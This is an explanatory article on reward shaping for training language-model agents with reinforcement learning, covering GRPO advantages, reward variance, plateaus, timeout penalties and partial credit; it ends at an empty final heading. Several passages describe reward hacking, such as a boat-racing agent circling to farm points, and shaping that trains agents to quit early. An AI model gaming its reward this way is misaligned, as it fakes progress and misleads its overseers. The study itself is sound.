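# Reward shaping failures in training AI agents: generous rewards, plateaus, timeout penalties and efficiency bonuses

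## How an agent learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Companies and research groups use it to train AI agents, which are language models that act in steps, calling tools and reading the output, until they submit their work or reach a limit. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Designers often add to this, for example by rewarding partial progress or fast completion, or by penalising the agent for running out of time. These additions are called reward shaping. They sometimes speed up training, but they can also stall it or train an agent to do something nobody wanted.

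### One task, from bug report to update

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) gives a bug in DeepChem, an open-source chemistry library, as a sample of the tasks used to train a 72-billion-parameter model. DeepChem stores a dataset in pieces. After a user replaced one piece with a version one row shorter, the library still reported ten rows, although only nine remained.

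The agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the code in a sealed-off environment. On each turn it writes some reasoning and one command. It can search and open files, replace a range of lines, run ordinary shell commands, and submit its changes. A sensible attempt would open the file that defines the dataset, write a short script that reproduces the wrong row count, change the code (the developers' own fix adds a single line), run the script again, and submit. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

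A program then scores the rollout. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training methods for coding agents, describes a typical procedure. The program starts a fresh container, resets the code to its original state, applies the agent's changes, restores the protected test files, and runs the tests. Because the test files are restored, an agent gains nothing by editing them. The reward is 1 only if every test that failed because of the bug now passes and every test that passed before still does. Any other rollout gets 0, whether it came very close or did nothing.

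Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that training alternates between two operations: the agent attempts a batch of tasks, and then the training software updates the model's weights based on those attempts. In the oldest method of this family, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) take as their starting point in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, the update makes actions in high-reward rollouts more likely and those in low-reward rollouts less likely. It applies only to the tokens (words and word fragments) that the agent wrote, not to the file contents and error messages that the tools returned. No one shows the agent the correct line of code, so it has to find a fix by itself before the update can make that fix more common.

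### Better or worse than the other attempts

A reward of 1 means little without a baseline to compare it with. If the agent always solves a task, another reward of 1 provides no new information. The update therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse a rollout scored than the baseline. The update makes the rollout's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

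An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a second model, often about as large as the agent, that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples several rollouts of the same task and uses their average as the baseline. For a group with rewards r_1, r_2 and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

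A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Standard-deviation normalisation means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per maths question. Coding rollouts take far more computation, so groups are smaller. Golubev and colleagues use 10 rollouts per task, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses 8 per task, with 16 tasks at a time. GRPO is the most common choice for agents, according to Wolfe, though the developers of GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks.

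With four rollouts the arithmetic fits in a small table.

| Rewards | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, the two successful rollouts get a push up and the two failures an equal push down. A lone success among failures gets a bigger push, which is sensible, since it is the rarer find. The bottom two rows are the awkward ones. Every rollout equals the average, so the top of the fraction is 0. So is the bottom, and 0/0 has no value; Golubev and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result 0. Four perfect fixes and four total failures then have exactly the same effect on the model, namely none. These are unanimous groups. (Scores that differ but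 bunch together can slow learning as well, which is what experiments on reward variance examine.)

If an agent solves a task with probability p, ten attempts will all succeed or all fail with probability p^10 + (1 − p)^10. That is about 0.2% at p = 0.5, but about 90% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Since the agent learns from groups with mixed results, nearly all the learning comes from tasks of middling difficulty, and the set of such tasks changes as the agent improves.

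*DAPO* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that the share of questions with only correct answers grew throughout training, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch. It therefore drew extra questions and discarded groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong. This step raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50. *DAPO* added it last, on top of four other changes, so the eight-point gain may not carry over to a simpler set-up. The model was also producing single answers, not agent rollouts. Golubev and colleagues also drop zero-advantage rollouts when they train their coding agent.

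### One verdict for every action

In its usual form, GRPO gives each rollout one advantage and applies it to every token the agent wrote. Suppose a rollout on the DeepChem bug finds the right file and writes a script that reproduces the wrong row count, but then breaks the indentation in the final edit and scores 0. If other rollouts in the group succeeded, its advantage is negative, and the update discourages the good search and the good script along with the bad edit. Conversely, when a rollout succeeds after wandering through a dozen irrelevant files, the update makes the wandering more likely.

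Over enough rollouts much of this should cancel out, because agents find the right file more often in successes than in failures. But that takes many rollouts, and Golubev and colleagues call the resulting updates noisy and inefficient. There may also be lasting harm. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small agents on simple games. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent's written reasoning shrank from about 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Some rollouts with incoherent reasoning still earned high rewards. Wang and colleagues presume that a reward at the end of a long game often fails to separate sound reasoning from lucky trial and error, which is a reasonable guess given how the advantage works.

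### Why designers add to the outcome reward

A reward is sparse if it arrives rarely and dense if it arrives often or in fine grades. Outcome rewards are sparse, and they get sparser as tasks get longer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with its length. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes 50 steps about 8% of the time and 200 steps roughly once in 29,000 attempts. Real agents do recover from mistakes, so their odds are better than this, but the odds still fall as tasks get longer. *SWE-MILE* (2026), which adds rewards for milestones on the way to a fix, allows coding rollouts of 200 turns in one set-up and 500 in another. An outcome reward alone would give the agent only one number to learn from after as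 many as 500 turns.

A "dense" reward can mean either of two remedies. The designer can reward individual steps during the rollout. *DeepSeekMath* tried this for maths, with a model that scored each step of the reasoning. Or the designer can keep a single reward at the end but give partial credit for incomplete progress. Partial credit helps when all the rollouts in a group would otherwise get the same reward. For example, four failed rollouts that pass 0, 2, 2 and 5 of the tests no longer all score the same. However, every action within a rollout still gets the same advantage.

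In *WEAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared sparse and graded rewards by training two models on large coding tasks, each made up of several related changes to one project, with eight rollouts per task. They then measured how many held-out tasks the agents solved completely. An all-or-nothing reward added at most 0.7 percentage points to the starting model's score. Rewarding the fraction of target tests passed added 1.7 points on both models. Their full reward added 3.7 points on the smaller model and 4.3 on the larger.

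The full reward is a weighted sum of four components, which a program computes separately. Half the weight goes to a measure of partial progress that gives a later change no more credit than the changes it depends on. The other components are the fraction of tests passed, a bonus for solving the whole task, and a penalty for breaking things that worked. The comparison slightly overstates the full reward's advantage, because Li and colleagues also ordered the tasks from simple to complex when they trained with it. They attribute about one point to that ordering. Both graded rewards still did better than the all-or-nothing one.

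The update follows any difference in reward, including differences the designer did not mean to matter. Golubev and colleagues' reward has an example, though they don't discuss it. They add a penalty to their test-based reward for rollouts of more than ten steps, and in the first stage of training it grows linearly to −1 at the 40-step limit. If four rollouts all fail, two after 10 steps and two after 40, their rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1. Their advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two correct fixes and two failures. Without the penalty, this group would not have affected the update, but now it trains the agent to give up early. This did no visible damage in their run, and the agent's rollouts grew longer in the second stage. It could do damage on a harder set of tasks, where more groups would consist entirely of failures.

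Yang and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to exploit any component added to its reward. Sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they have so few components.

### Four reasons for a flat curve

A plateau is a stretch of training in which performance on the real task stops improving, whether or not the reward still rises. Several different faults cause plateaus, and a fix for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

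An agent may have no successes to learn from if its tasks are too hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026) logs a series of attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter coding agent. The first version, which used a pass-or-fail test reward, collapsed within about 30 steps into outputs roughly four tokens long. By the sixth version, training was stable up to step 146, but the agent still wasn't learning. The log attributes this to tasks too hard for a model of that size, not a bug. A run with easier tasks or a larger model would test that explanation.

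Updates also stop if every rollout gets the maximum reward, because the rewards within each group are then identical. This can happen even if the agent is still poor at harder tasks outside the training set. Golubev and colleagues guard against both uniform failure and uniform success between their two stages of training. They remove tasks that the agent has never solved and tasks with a success rate of two thirds, which together with their other changes reduces the pool from 7,249 tasks to 2,028. The spread of rewards is also worth watching. In one run by Wang and colleagues, on a grid game called Frozen Lake, the spread fell sharply at step 40, when performance was close to its best, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

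A rising reward doesn't prove that an agent is getting better at its task either. Yang and colleagues retell the well-known case of a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better at the task it was meant to measure. Training looks healthy on a chart of reward alone, and the plateau in task performance shows up only if someone measures it separately.

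Finally, the agent may be learning well but reaching its limit on turns or tokens before a slow but sound approach can succeed. Changing the reward for success won't help a rollout that ends before the agent can submit. Researchers disagree about whether to penalise such rollouts, score them as failures or mask them (leave them out of the update). Golubev and colleagues saw their agent level off with a limit of 40 turns and about 65,000 tokens. After they doubled both limits, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug fixes, rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. The agent also took more steps and submitted more often.

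The new limits may not explain the gain, because the task pool, the batch size and a cap on the size of each update changed at the same time. The earlier model was also tested with the shorter token limit, so some of the gain may come from the longer limit during testing rather than from better training. On two newer sets of tasks, the scores changed only within the noise, from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other.

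Raising an agent's turn limit in stages may work better than starting with a generous one. Wolfe describes experiments with the AgentGym-RL training framework in which agents with a fixed limit of 10 turns improved at first and then collapsed. Training was more stable when the limit rose from 8 turns to 12 and then 15.

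## Reward-variance experiments: why bunched scores slow learning

An agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, and it learns slowly when the rewards differ only slightly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how training slows as rewards bunch together. They studied chatbots rather than agents. No test can check most chatbot answers, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward.

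### Why low variance slows training

Reward variance measures how widely rewards vary across the answers a model is likely to give to a task. It depends on both the model and the reward function. For example, a reward function that separates excellent answers from good ones but scores all bad answers alike produces almost no variance for a model that writes only bad answers.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

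(average reward variance at the start of training)^(−1/3)

If the gaps between scores shrink to a quarter of their size, the variance falls to a sixteenth and this minimum time grows about 2.5 times. Real training may slow down more, because the theorem gives only a lower limit. The limit also depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of an answer, and the strength of the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

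The proof concerns the gradient, the change to the model's weights that raises the average reward fastest. Each possible answer contributes to the gradient in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. If all the likely answers score about the same, these contributions are tiny, and so is the gradient. Earlier work had shown this. Razin and colleagues proved that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives, which determine how fast the gradient changes, are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once the weights begin to move.

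A more accurate reward model can train a chatbot more slowly. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the right order, which doesn't take into account how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 rank three answers just as well as 0, 0.5 and 1. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow if its scores are close enough together. Training can even be fast with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good answer far above the rest and the chatbot already gives that answer now and then.

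The theory simplifies training by treating it as a continuous process with exact gradients, whereas real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from a few samples. The comparison of accurate and inaccurate rewards also assumes a model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, so nothing it learns about one answer carries over to similar ones. The theorem applies to raw rewards, before any division by the standard deviation.

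### Accurate rewards that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested their predictions on the language model Pythia-2.8B. Because human ratings are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models to imitate it, varying how much of the training data came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a version of ArmoRM that ranked every answer the same way but gave scores that were closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that their variances could be compared.

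The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The reward model trained only on the chatbot's own answers ranked just 66% of pairs of such answers correctly, but its variance was 0.63. Over six passes through the prompts, training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

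After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from a handful of rewards, and the negative correlation is partly due to the choice to include a perfectly accurate reward with low variance.

High variance isn't enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several chatbots with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, which was inaccurate, had the highest variance for every chatbot. Its own scores rose the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match. Multiplying every reward by a constant to raise the variance also magnifies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the results in preliminary experiments.

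### Do generous rewards cause plateaus?

These results suggest that a generous reward could cause a plateau. Suppose a coding agent gets 0.8 for a near miss and 1 for a complete fix. Once it reliably produces near misses, it has only 0.2 left to gain. If a near miss earned 0.2 instead, the agent would have 0.8 left to gain. Whether the generous scheme trains more slowly depends on the training method and the quality of the grader.

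Each group in the table has three near misses and one complete fix. In the last two rows, each of the grader's scores is 0.05 too high or too low.

| Scheme | Scores | Advantages without normalisation | Advantages with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05, +0.15 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Strict | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, +0.6 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
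| Generous, noisy grader | 0.85, 0.75, 0.75, 0.95 | +0.025, −0.075, −0.075, +0.125 | +0.30, −0.90, −0.90, +1.51 |
| Strict, noisy grader | 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.95 | −0.125, −0.225, −0.225, +0.575 | −0.37, −0.67, −0.67, +1.72 |

Without standard-deviation normalisation, the generous scheme's advantages are a quarter the size of the other scheme's, but normalisation makes them equal. So if the grader is exact, a generous score for near misses doesn't by itself slow down standard GRPO.

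With a noisy grader, however, the lucky near miss in the third row gets a positive advantage under the generous scheme, so training makes a failed attempt more likely. The same error of 0.05 leaves the advantage negative under the strict scheme, where it is a sixteenth of the gap rather than a quarter.

Normalisation does even more damage if no rollout succeeds. Suppose four equally good near misses score 0.85, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 because of a grading error. Their advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as if only the first rollout had fixed the bug. This can happen under the strict scheme too. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, derives the general rule that if one reward in a group is higher than the rest by any amount, it gets the same advantage as a full success among failures. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, instead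 of the group, keeps small differences small.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards improved results when the rewards were fine-grained and noisy, but made little difference on maths problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that, with the division, a group scoring 0, 0.5, 1 and one scoring 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 end up with similar advantages. In its one diagnostic comparison, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak.

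But removing the division can also cause problems. When *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a tool-calling task with separate rewards for correctness and format, 0% of outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76% with the division.

### Constant bonuses, narrow gaps and ceilings

"Generous" can also mean that every rollout gets a bonus. Adding 0.8 to each reward turns 0, 0, 0, 1 into 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.8. The group's average also rises by 0.8, so GRPO's advantages don't change, with or without normalisation. The bonus cancels in PPO too, once its second model has learned to predict the higher rewards. A constant bonus harms the oldest method, which has no baseline. When every reward is positive, that method makes everything the agent tried more likely, and the useful signal lies only in how much these increases differ. Some bonuses become constant during training, such as one for valid formatting,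 which separates rollouts at first but cancels once they are all valid.

A narrow gap between good and best, as in the 0.8 scheme, mainly harms methods that subtract an average but don't divide by the standard deviation. One is RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. Razin and colleagues used it in their main experiments. Another is Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

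Even for these methods, the slowdown may be smaller than calculated. Most training runs use Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales updates according to their recent size. If the gap is four times narrower on every task, the optimiser makes up for much of the difference. It can't if only some tasks have narrow gaps, because the tasks with wide gaps then dominate the update.

A reward ceiling that most rollouts reach harms all of these methods. Suppose the reward stops at 1 once 80% of the tests pass. If an agent always passes at least 80%, every rollout in a group gets the same reward, and normalisation can't recover the differences in how many tests they passed. PPO stalls as well, because its second model learns to predict a reward of 1 and the advantages shrink to zero.

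*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding made-up answers with a reward of 0 to a group of perfect scores as a possible fix. By its formula, adding one zero to eight perfect answers gives each perfect answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight zeros gives 0.97. But larger advantages didn't improve performance. That makes sense because all the real answers still get the same advantage, so the update can't favour the better ones. The agent needs harder tasks or a reward that keeps rising above 80%.

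### The Echo Trap

Bunched rewards can also be a warning that training is about to fail. In experiments on small agents, Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw a pattern they named the Echo Trap. The agent settles on a few phrases and habits that earned rewards earlier, its rollouts become more alike, and their rewards bunch together. Then the gradient spikes and performance collapses, usually permanently.

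In the Bandit game, the agent chooses between a safe option that always pays 0.15 and a risky one that pays 1 a quarter of the time. With PPO, the spread of rewards reached its lowest point around step 70, the average reward peaked at step 120, and the gradient spiked at step 170. The falling spread gave a similar early warning in Frozen Lake but none in Sokoban, because there the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10. A falling spread can also mean success, since an agent that has mastered a game will get the same high reward every time.

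As a remedy, Wang and colleagues ranked the tasks in each batch by the standard deviation of their rewards and trained only on the top portion. Without this filtering, PPO training on Frozen Lake stayed stable for about 100 steps. Keeping the top 75% of tasks extended this to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. Filtering also helped less on WebShop, an online-shopping task where rewards stayed well spread out without it.

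Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, offer an explanation for why removing tasks with bunched rewards helps so much. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a bonus for varied output, neither of which depends on whether the agent did well. When they sorted tasks by reward variance, the reward's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance, while the contribution from the penalty and bonus stayed the same. The penalty and bonus therefore dominate the update on low-variance tasks, and the agent drifts towards reasoning that is fluent and varied but has little to do with the task.

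To test this, they trained four 3-billion-parameter agents on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the tasks ranked by reward variance. The two agents trained on high-variance tasks reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the two trained on low-variance tasks. This is good evidence that high-variance tasks are more useful for training, but they also tend to be of medium difficulty, so the test can't fully separate the effect of variance from that of difficulty.

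The benefit of filtering varied widely. In *RAGEN-2*, it raised PPO's best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and GRPO's from 12.1% to 21.1%. But on Frozen Lake, it lowered GRPO's from 70.9% to 67.9%. Dr. GRPO gained only 0.8 points on average over four tasks. These figures are the best scores during each run, which make an unstable method look better than it is.

Filtering seems to work when some tasks have much higher reward variance than others. When the variance is similar across tasks, filtering throws away useful data. It can also work poorly when luck affects rewards. In Frozen Lake, slippery ice can send moves astray, so two rollouts may get different rewards for equally good play. As the researchers made the moves more random, filtering kept its advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% to 100%.

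The Qwen team at Alibaba may have encountered the Echo Trap at a much larger scale. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), they trained models to predict how software environments respond to an agent. Training collapsed quickly when they cut each recorded session into several examples with the same long beginning. Using one example per session fixed the problem. They consider the collapse related to the Echo Trap, but they don't report the reward variance that would confirm this.

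### Dropping, replacing or avoiding unanimous groups

Dynamic sampling, *DAPO*'s practice of replacing unanimous groups, is a simple form of filtering by reward variance. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same rule to a search agent. Later tests of the rule have had mixed results.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling raised the training objective but not task accuracy, and used more computing power. The paper suggests that the method may remove all the correct answers to a prompt, leaving only worse ones to compare. But *DAPO* drops whole groups of answers, not individual correct ones, so either this explanation is wrong or the implementation differed.

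*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that dropping unanimous groups biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty. If an agent solves a task 2% of the time, eight rollouts include a success only about 15% of the time, so dynamic sampling usually discards the task. With 64 rollouts the chance is about 73%, so *Reinforce-Ada* gives hard tasks more attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) also found that removing rollouts with zero advantage was less efficient and produced lower scores than its own method, which allocates rollouts adaptively.

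Dynamic sampling also generates rollouts that it then throws away. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026), which trains web agents, notes that this waste grows as the agent improves and more groups receive identical rewards. Its method instead predicts which tasks will give mixed results and samples those. This led to a higher average score than dynamic sampling, with fewer rollouts and tool calls. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops groups partway through if they seem likely to end with identical rewards.

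The most detailed comparison is by Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*. Before training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's eight answers all received the same score on 51% of a pool of about 38,000 maths problems. The method sorts problems into categories by how often the untrained model solves them. During training, it estimates how much the rewards vary in each category and mostly picks problems from those where they vary most.

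| Way of choosing problems | Accuracy on held-out problems | Answers generated |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2% | 16,000 |
| Remove problems the untrained model always or never solved | 41.2% | 16,000 |
| Koyluoglu's method | 42.3% | 16,000 |
| *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 34,280 |

Dynamic sampling clearly beat random choice here, but it needed about twice as many answers as Koyluoglu's method to reach similar accuracy. Each figure is the average of two runs, and single runs typically vary by about 0.8 points, so the accuracy gap between dynamic sampling and Koyluoglu's method could be noise. The advantage of Koyluoglu's method over random choice shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5 in a test with twice as many trainable weights.

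Across ten combinations of batch size and group size, Koyluoglu found no correlation between the share of unanimous groups removed and the gain in accuracy, though ten combinations are too few to rule out a moderate one. With 32 problems and four answers each, the method removed 57% of unanimous groups and gained 2.1 points. With four problems and four answers each, it removed 55% but lost 1.4 points, so removing unanimous groups does not guarantee better learning. Gains were larger when each batch mixed several levels of difficulty, but deliberately increasing the mix helped much less than expected from this pattern.

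Koyluoglu also tried the method on an agent that researches financial questions and writes reports. A language model grades each report by the share of a checklist it satisfies, so most reports earn some credit. Only 1.1% of the groups had identical rewards throughout, but the rewards were close together in almost every group. The average standard deviation within a group was 0.07 for the hardest fifth of the questions and between 0.11 and 0.13 for the others. Reward variance was therefore a weak guide to which questions were worth training on. In a single run of each, the method needed only 45% as many rollouts as random choice to reach about the same score, but it did not score higher.

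Koyluoglu advises designing partial credit so that wrong answers earn little of it. For example, rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes can work, as long as wrong programs usually fail most of those tests.

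## Partial credit in tool-using agents: help, stalling and collapse

The size of a partial reward also affects how long an agent should keep trying. Suppose a coding agent has a partial fix that would earn a reward of 0.7, and a complete fix would earn 1. It can submit now or attempt the rest, but a failed attempt would ruin the partial fix and leave the agent with 0. The expected reward for continuing equals the agent's chance of success, so it should continue only if that chance is above 70%. If the partial fix would earn 0.2, the threshold falls to 20%. With a pure outcome reward, the partial fix earns nothing, so any chance of success justifies another attempt.

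If c is the credit in hand and b is the credit left after a failed attempt, carrying on pays when the chance of success is above

(c − b) / (1 − b)

| Credit in hand | Credit after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | any |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |

Training can make an agent follow this threshold even if the agent never calculates it. Suppose further attempts succeed 40% of the time. Rollouts that carry on from the 0.7 fix earn 0.4 on average, so training favours the ones that stop. The agent gets less practice at the hard part of the task, and its 40% success rate may never improve. The average reward rises towards 0.7 while complete fixes become rarer. If the partial fix earned 0.2, carrying on would earn twice as much on average as stopping.

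The example doesn't apply when an agent can't lose its progress. A search agent that has found two of three facts still has them after failing to find the third. A coding agent can save its partial fix and restore it later, though this only helps if the agent can tell that its new changes made things worse. In these cases even generous partial credit doesn't discourage another attempt, unless something else does, such as a penalty for extra steps.

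### Progress rewards that an agent can't farm

Partial credit causes a different problem if an agent can collect it repeatedly, as in the boat race mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game, CoastRunners, gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. Because the targets reappeared, the agent could circle and hit them again, and it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy from racing to circling.

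There was already a known safeguard against such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can add the following reward to each step without changing which behaviour is best:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the step and s′ is the situation after it. The potential Φ is any function that scores each situation, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls.

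*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the proof, gives an example with γ = 1. A cyclist moves along a line of positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each step has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the cyclist can ride back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. A potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal also adds 3 for a step forward, but it subtracts 3 for a step back. A round trip then earns −2, the same as with no bonus.

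The same cancellation happens on any loop, because with γ = 1 the added rewards sum to the final potential minus the starting potential, whatever route the agent takes. In the boat race, a potential could rise when the boat hit a target, but it would have to fall again when the target reappeared.

The guarantee also requires the potential to have the same value at the end of every episode, usually zero. If an agent starts at a potential of 0 and gives up at 0.7, it has collected 0.7 along the way and must lose that amount on the last step. If it keeps the 0.7, stopping early can again become the best choice.

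This condition makes potentials useless for standard GRPO. With γ = 1, all rollouts of a task start at the same potential and end at the same potential, so shaping adds the same constant to each rollout's reward, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Potentials can help only methods that give credit to individual steps. GRPO training usually uses partial credit that a failed rollout keeps at the end, which isn't guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour. According to Ng and colleagues, any other form of added reward may change the best behaviour unless the designer knows more about the task.

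Even where the guarantee holds, learning may not be faster. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a language model's estimates of progress as the potential. They checked the theorem on a task with three situations, using several potentials, including a deliberately wrong one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward. The best behaviour stayed the same every time. But a bad potential can still slow learning, and they leave its effect on speed to later experiments.

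Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a running estimate of each action's value, adding a potential leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one acts like wrong initial estimates that the learner must correct. Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to the reward that the best behaviour would earn from each situation, but that reward is hard to know for a task that no agent can yet do.

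### Two schemes with modest gains

Some partial-credit schemes have helped without this guarantee. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, trained agents that search for information before answering a question. Their Progressive Reward Shaping pays for basic skills first and for the answer only once those are in place. For short answers, the reward is

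R = R_process + R_format + R_answer

R_process is 1 if the software can parse every tool call and the final answer, 0 if it can parse only the tool calls, and −1 otherwise. R_format adds 0.1 for putting everything inside the right tags. R_answer ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answer's wording matches the reference. It counts only if R_process is 1.

R_answer is based on BLEU, a measure of translation quality that compares runs of up to four words. Standard BLEU can't give a full score to a correct answer shorter than four words, so it would have encouraged the agent to pad its answers. Su and colleagues changed the formula to use shorter runs for short answers.

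They used GRPO to compare this reward with one that paid 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. On seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 33.9% with the exact-match reward to 34.8%. They report this rise of 0.9 percentage points as a gain of 2.74%, which is relative to the baseline. The simple mean of the seven results, which differs from their average, rose from 27.5% to 31.9%. Four fifths of that rise comes from one set, Bamboogle, where the score rose from 8.3% to 33.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.4 points by their average.

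For long answers, the scheme also has a language model grade each answer for made-up claims, and it rewards similarity to the reference only if the answer passes. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that matched the reference rose from 72.6% to 73.0%, a difference of one or two answers on the 334-question test.

An 8-billion-parameter model improved much more at avoiding made-up claims, which it did in 83.9% of answers, up from 68.7%. All of that gain came from queries with several questions, where the pass rate rose from 12% to 77%. The pass rate fell by about four points or less on the other two types of query.

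Progressive Reward Shaping gave the agent more to learn from by greatly reducing the share of tasks with zero advantage, which was about 60% of each batch under the 0-or-1 reward. But accuracy rose only slightly, which suggests that many of the extra differences in reward had little to do with finding the right answer. The scheme may also discourage searching early in training, because a single malformed tool call cuts R_process from 1 to −1 and forfeits R_answer. This risk shrinks as the agent learns to format its calls.

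Instead of paying for stages, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, reward failed rollouts for resembling successful ones. Their agent solves maths problems by writing and running code, over at most three turns. A correct rollout gets 1 for its answer. A failed rollout gets

0.5 × (average similarity between its code and the code of the correct rollouts in its group)

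A separate model measures the similarity. The factor of 0.5 means that a near miss earns at most half the reward of a success. If no rollout in the group is correct, there is nothing to compare with, so they all get 0. The scheme therefore adds detail only to groups that already had a signal, and doesn't help with tasks that the agent always fails.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, Group Turn Policy Optimization averaged 51.3% on five maths tests, 1.5 points higher than GRPO's 49.8%. The similarity reward may account for only part of this gain, because the method also gives each turn its own reward and discounts later rewards.

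### A verification bonus that ended in collapse

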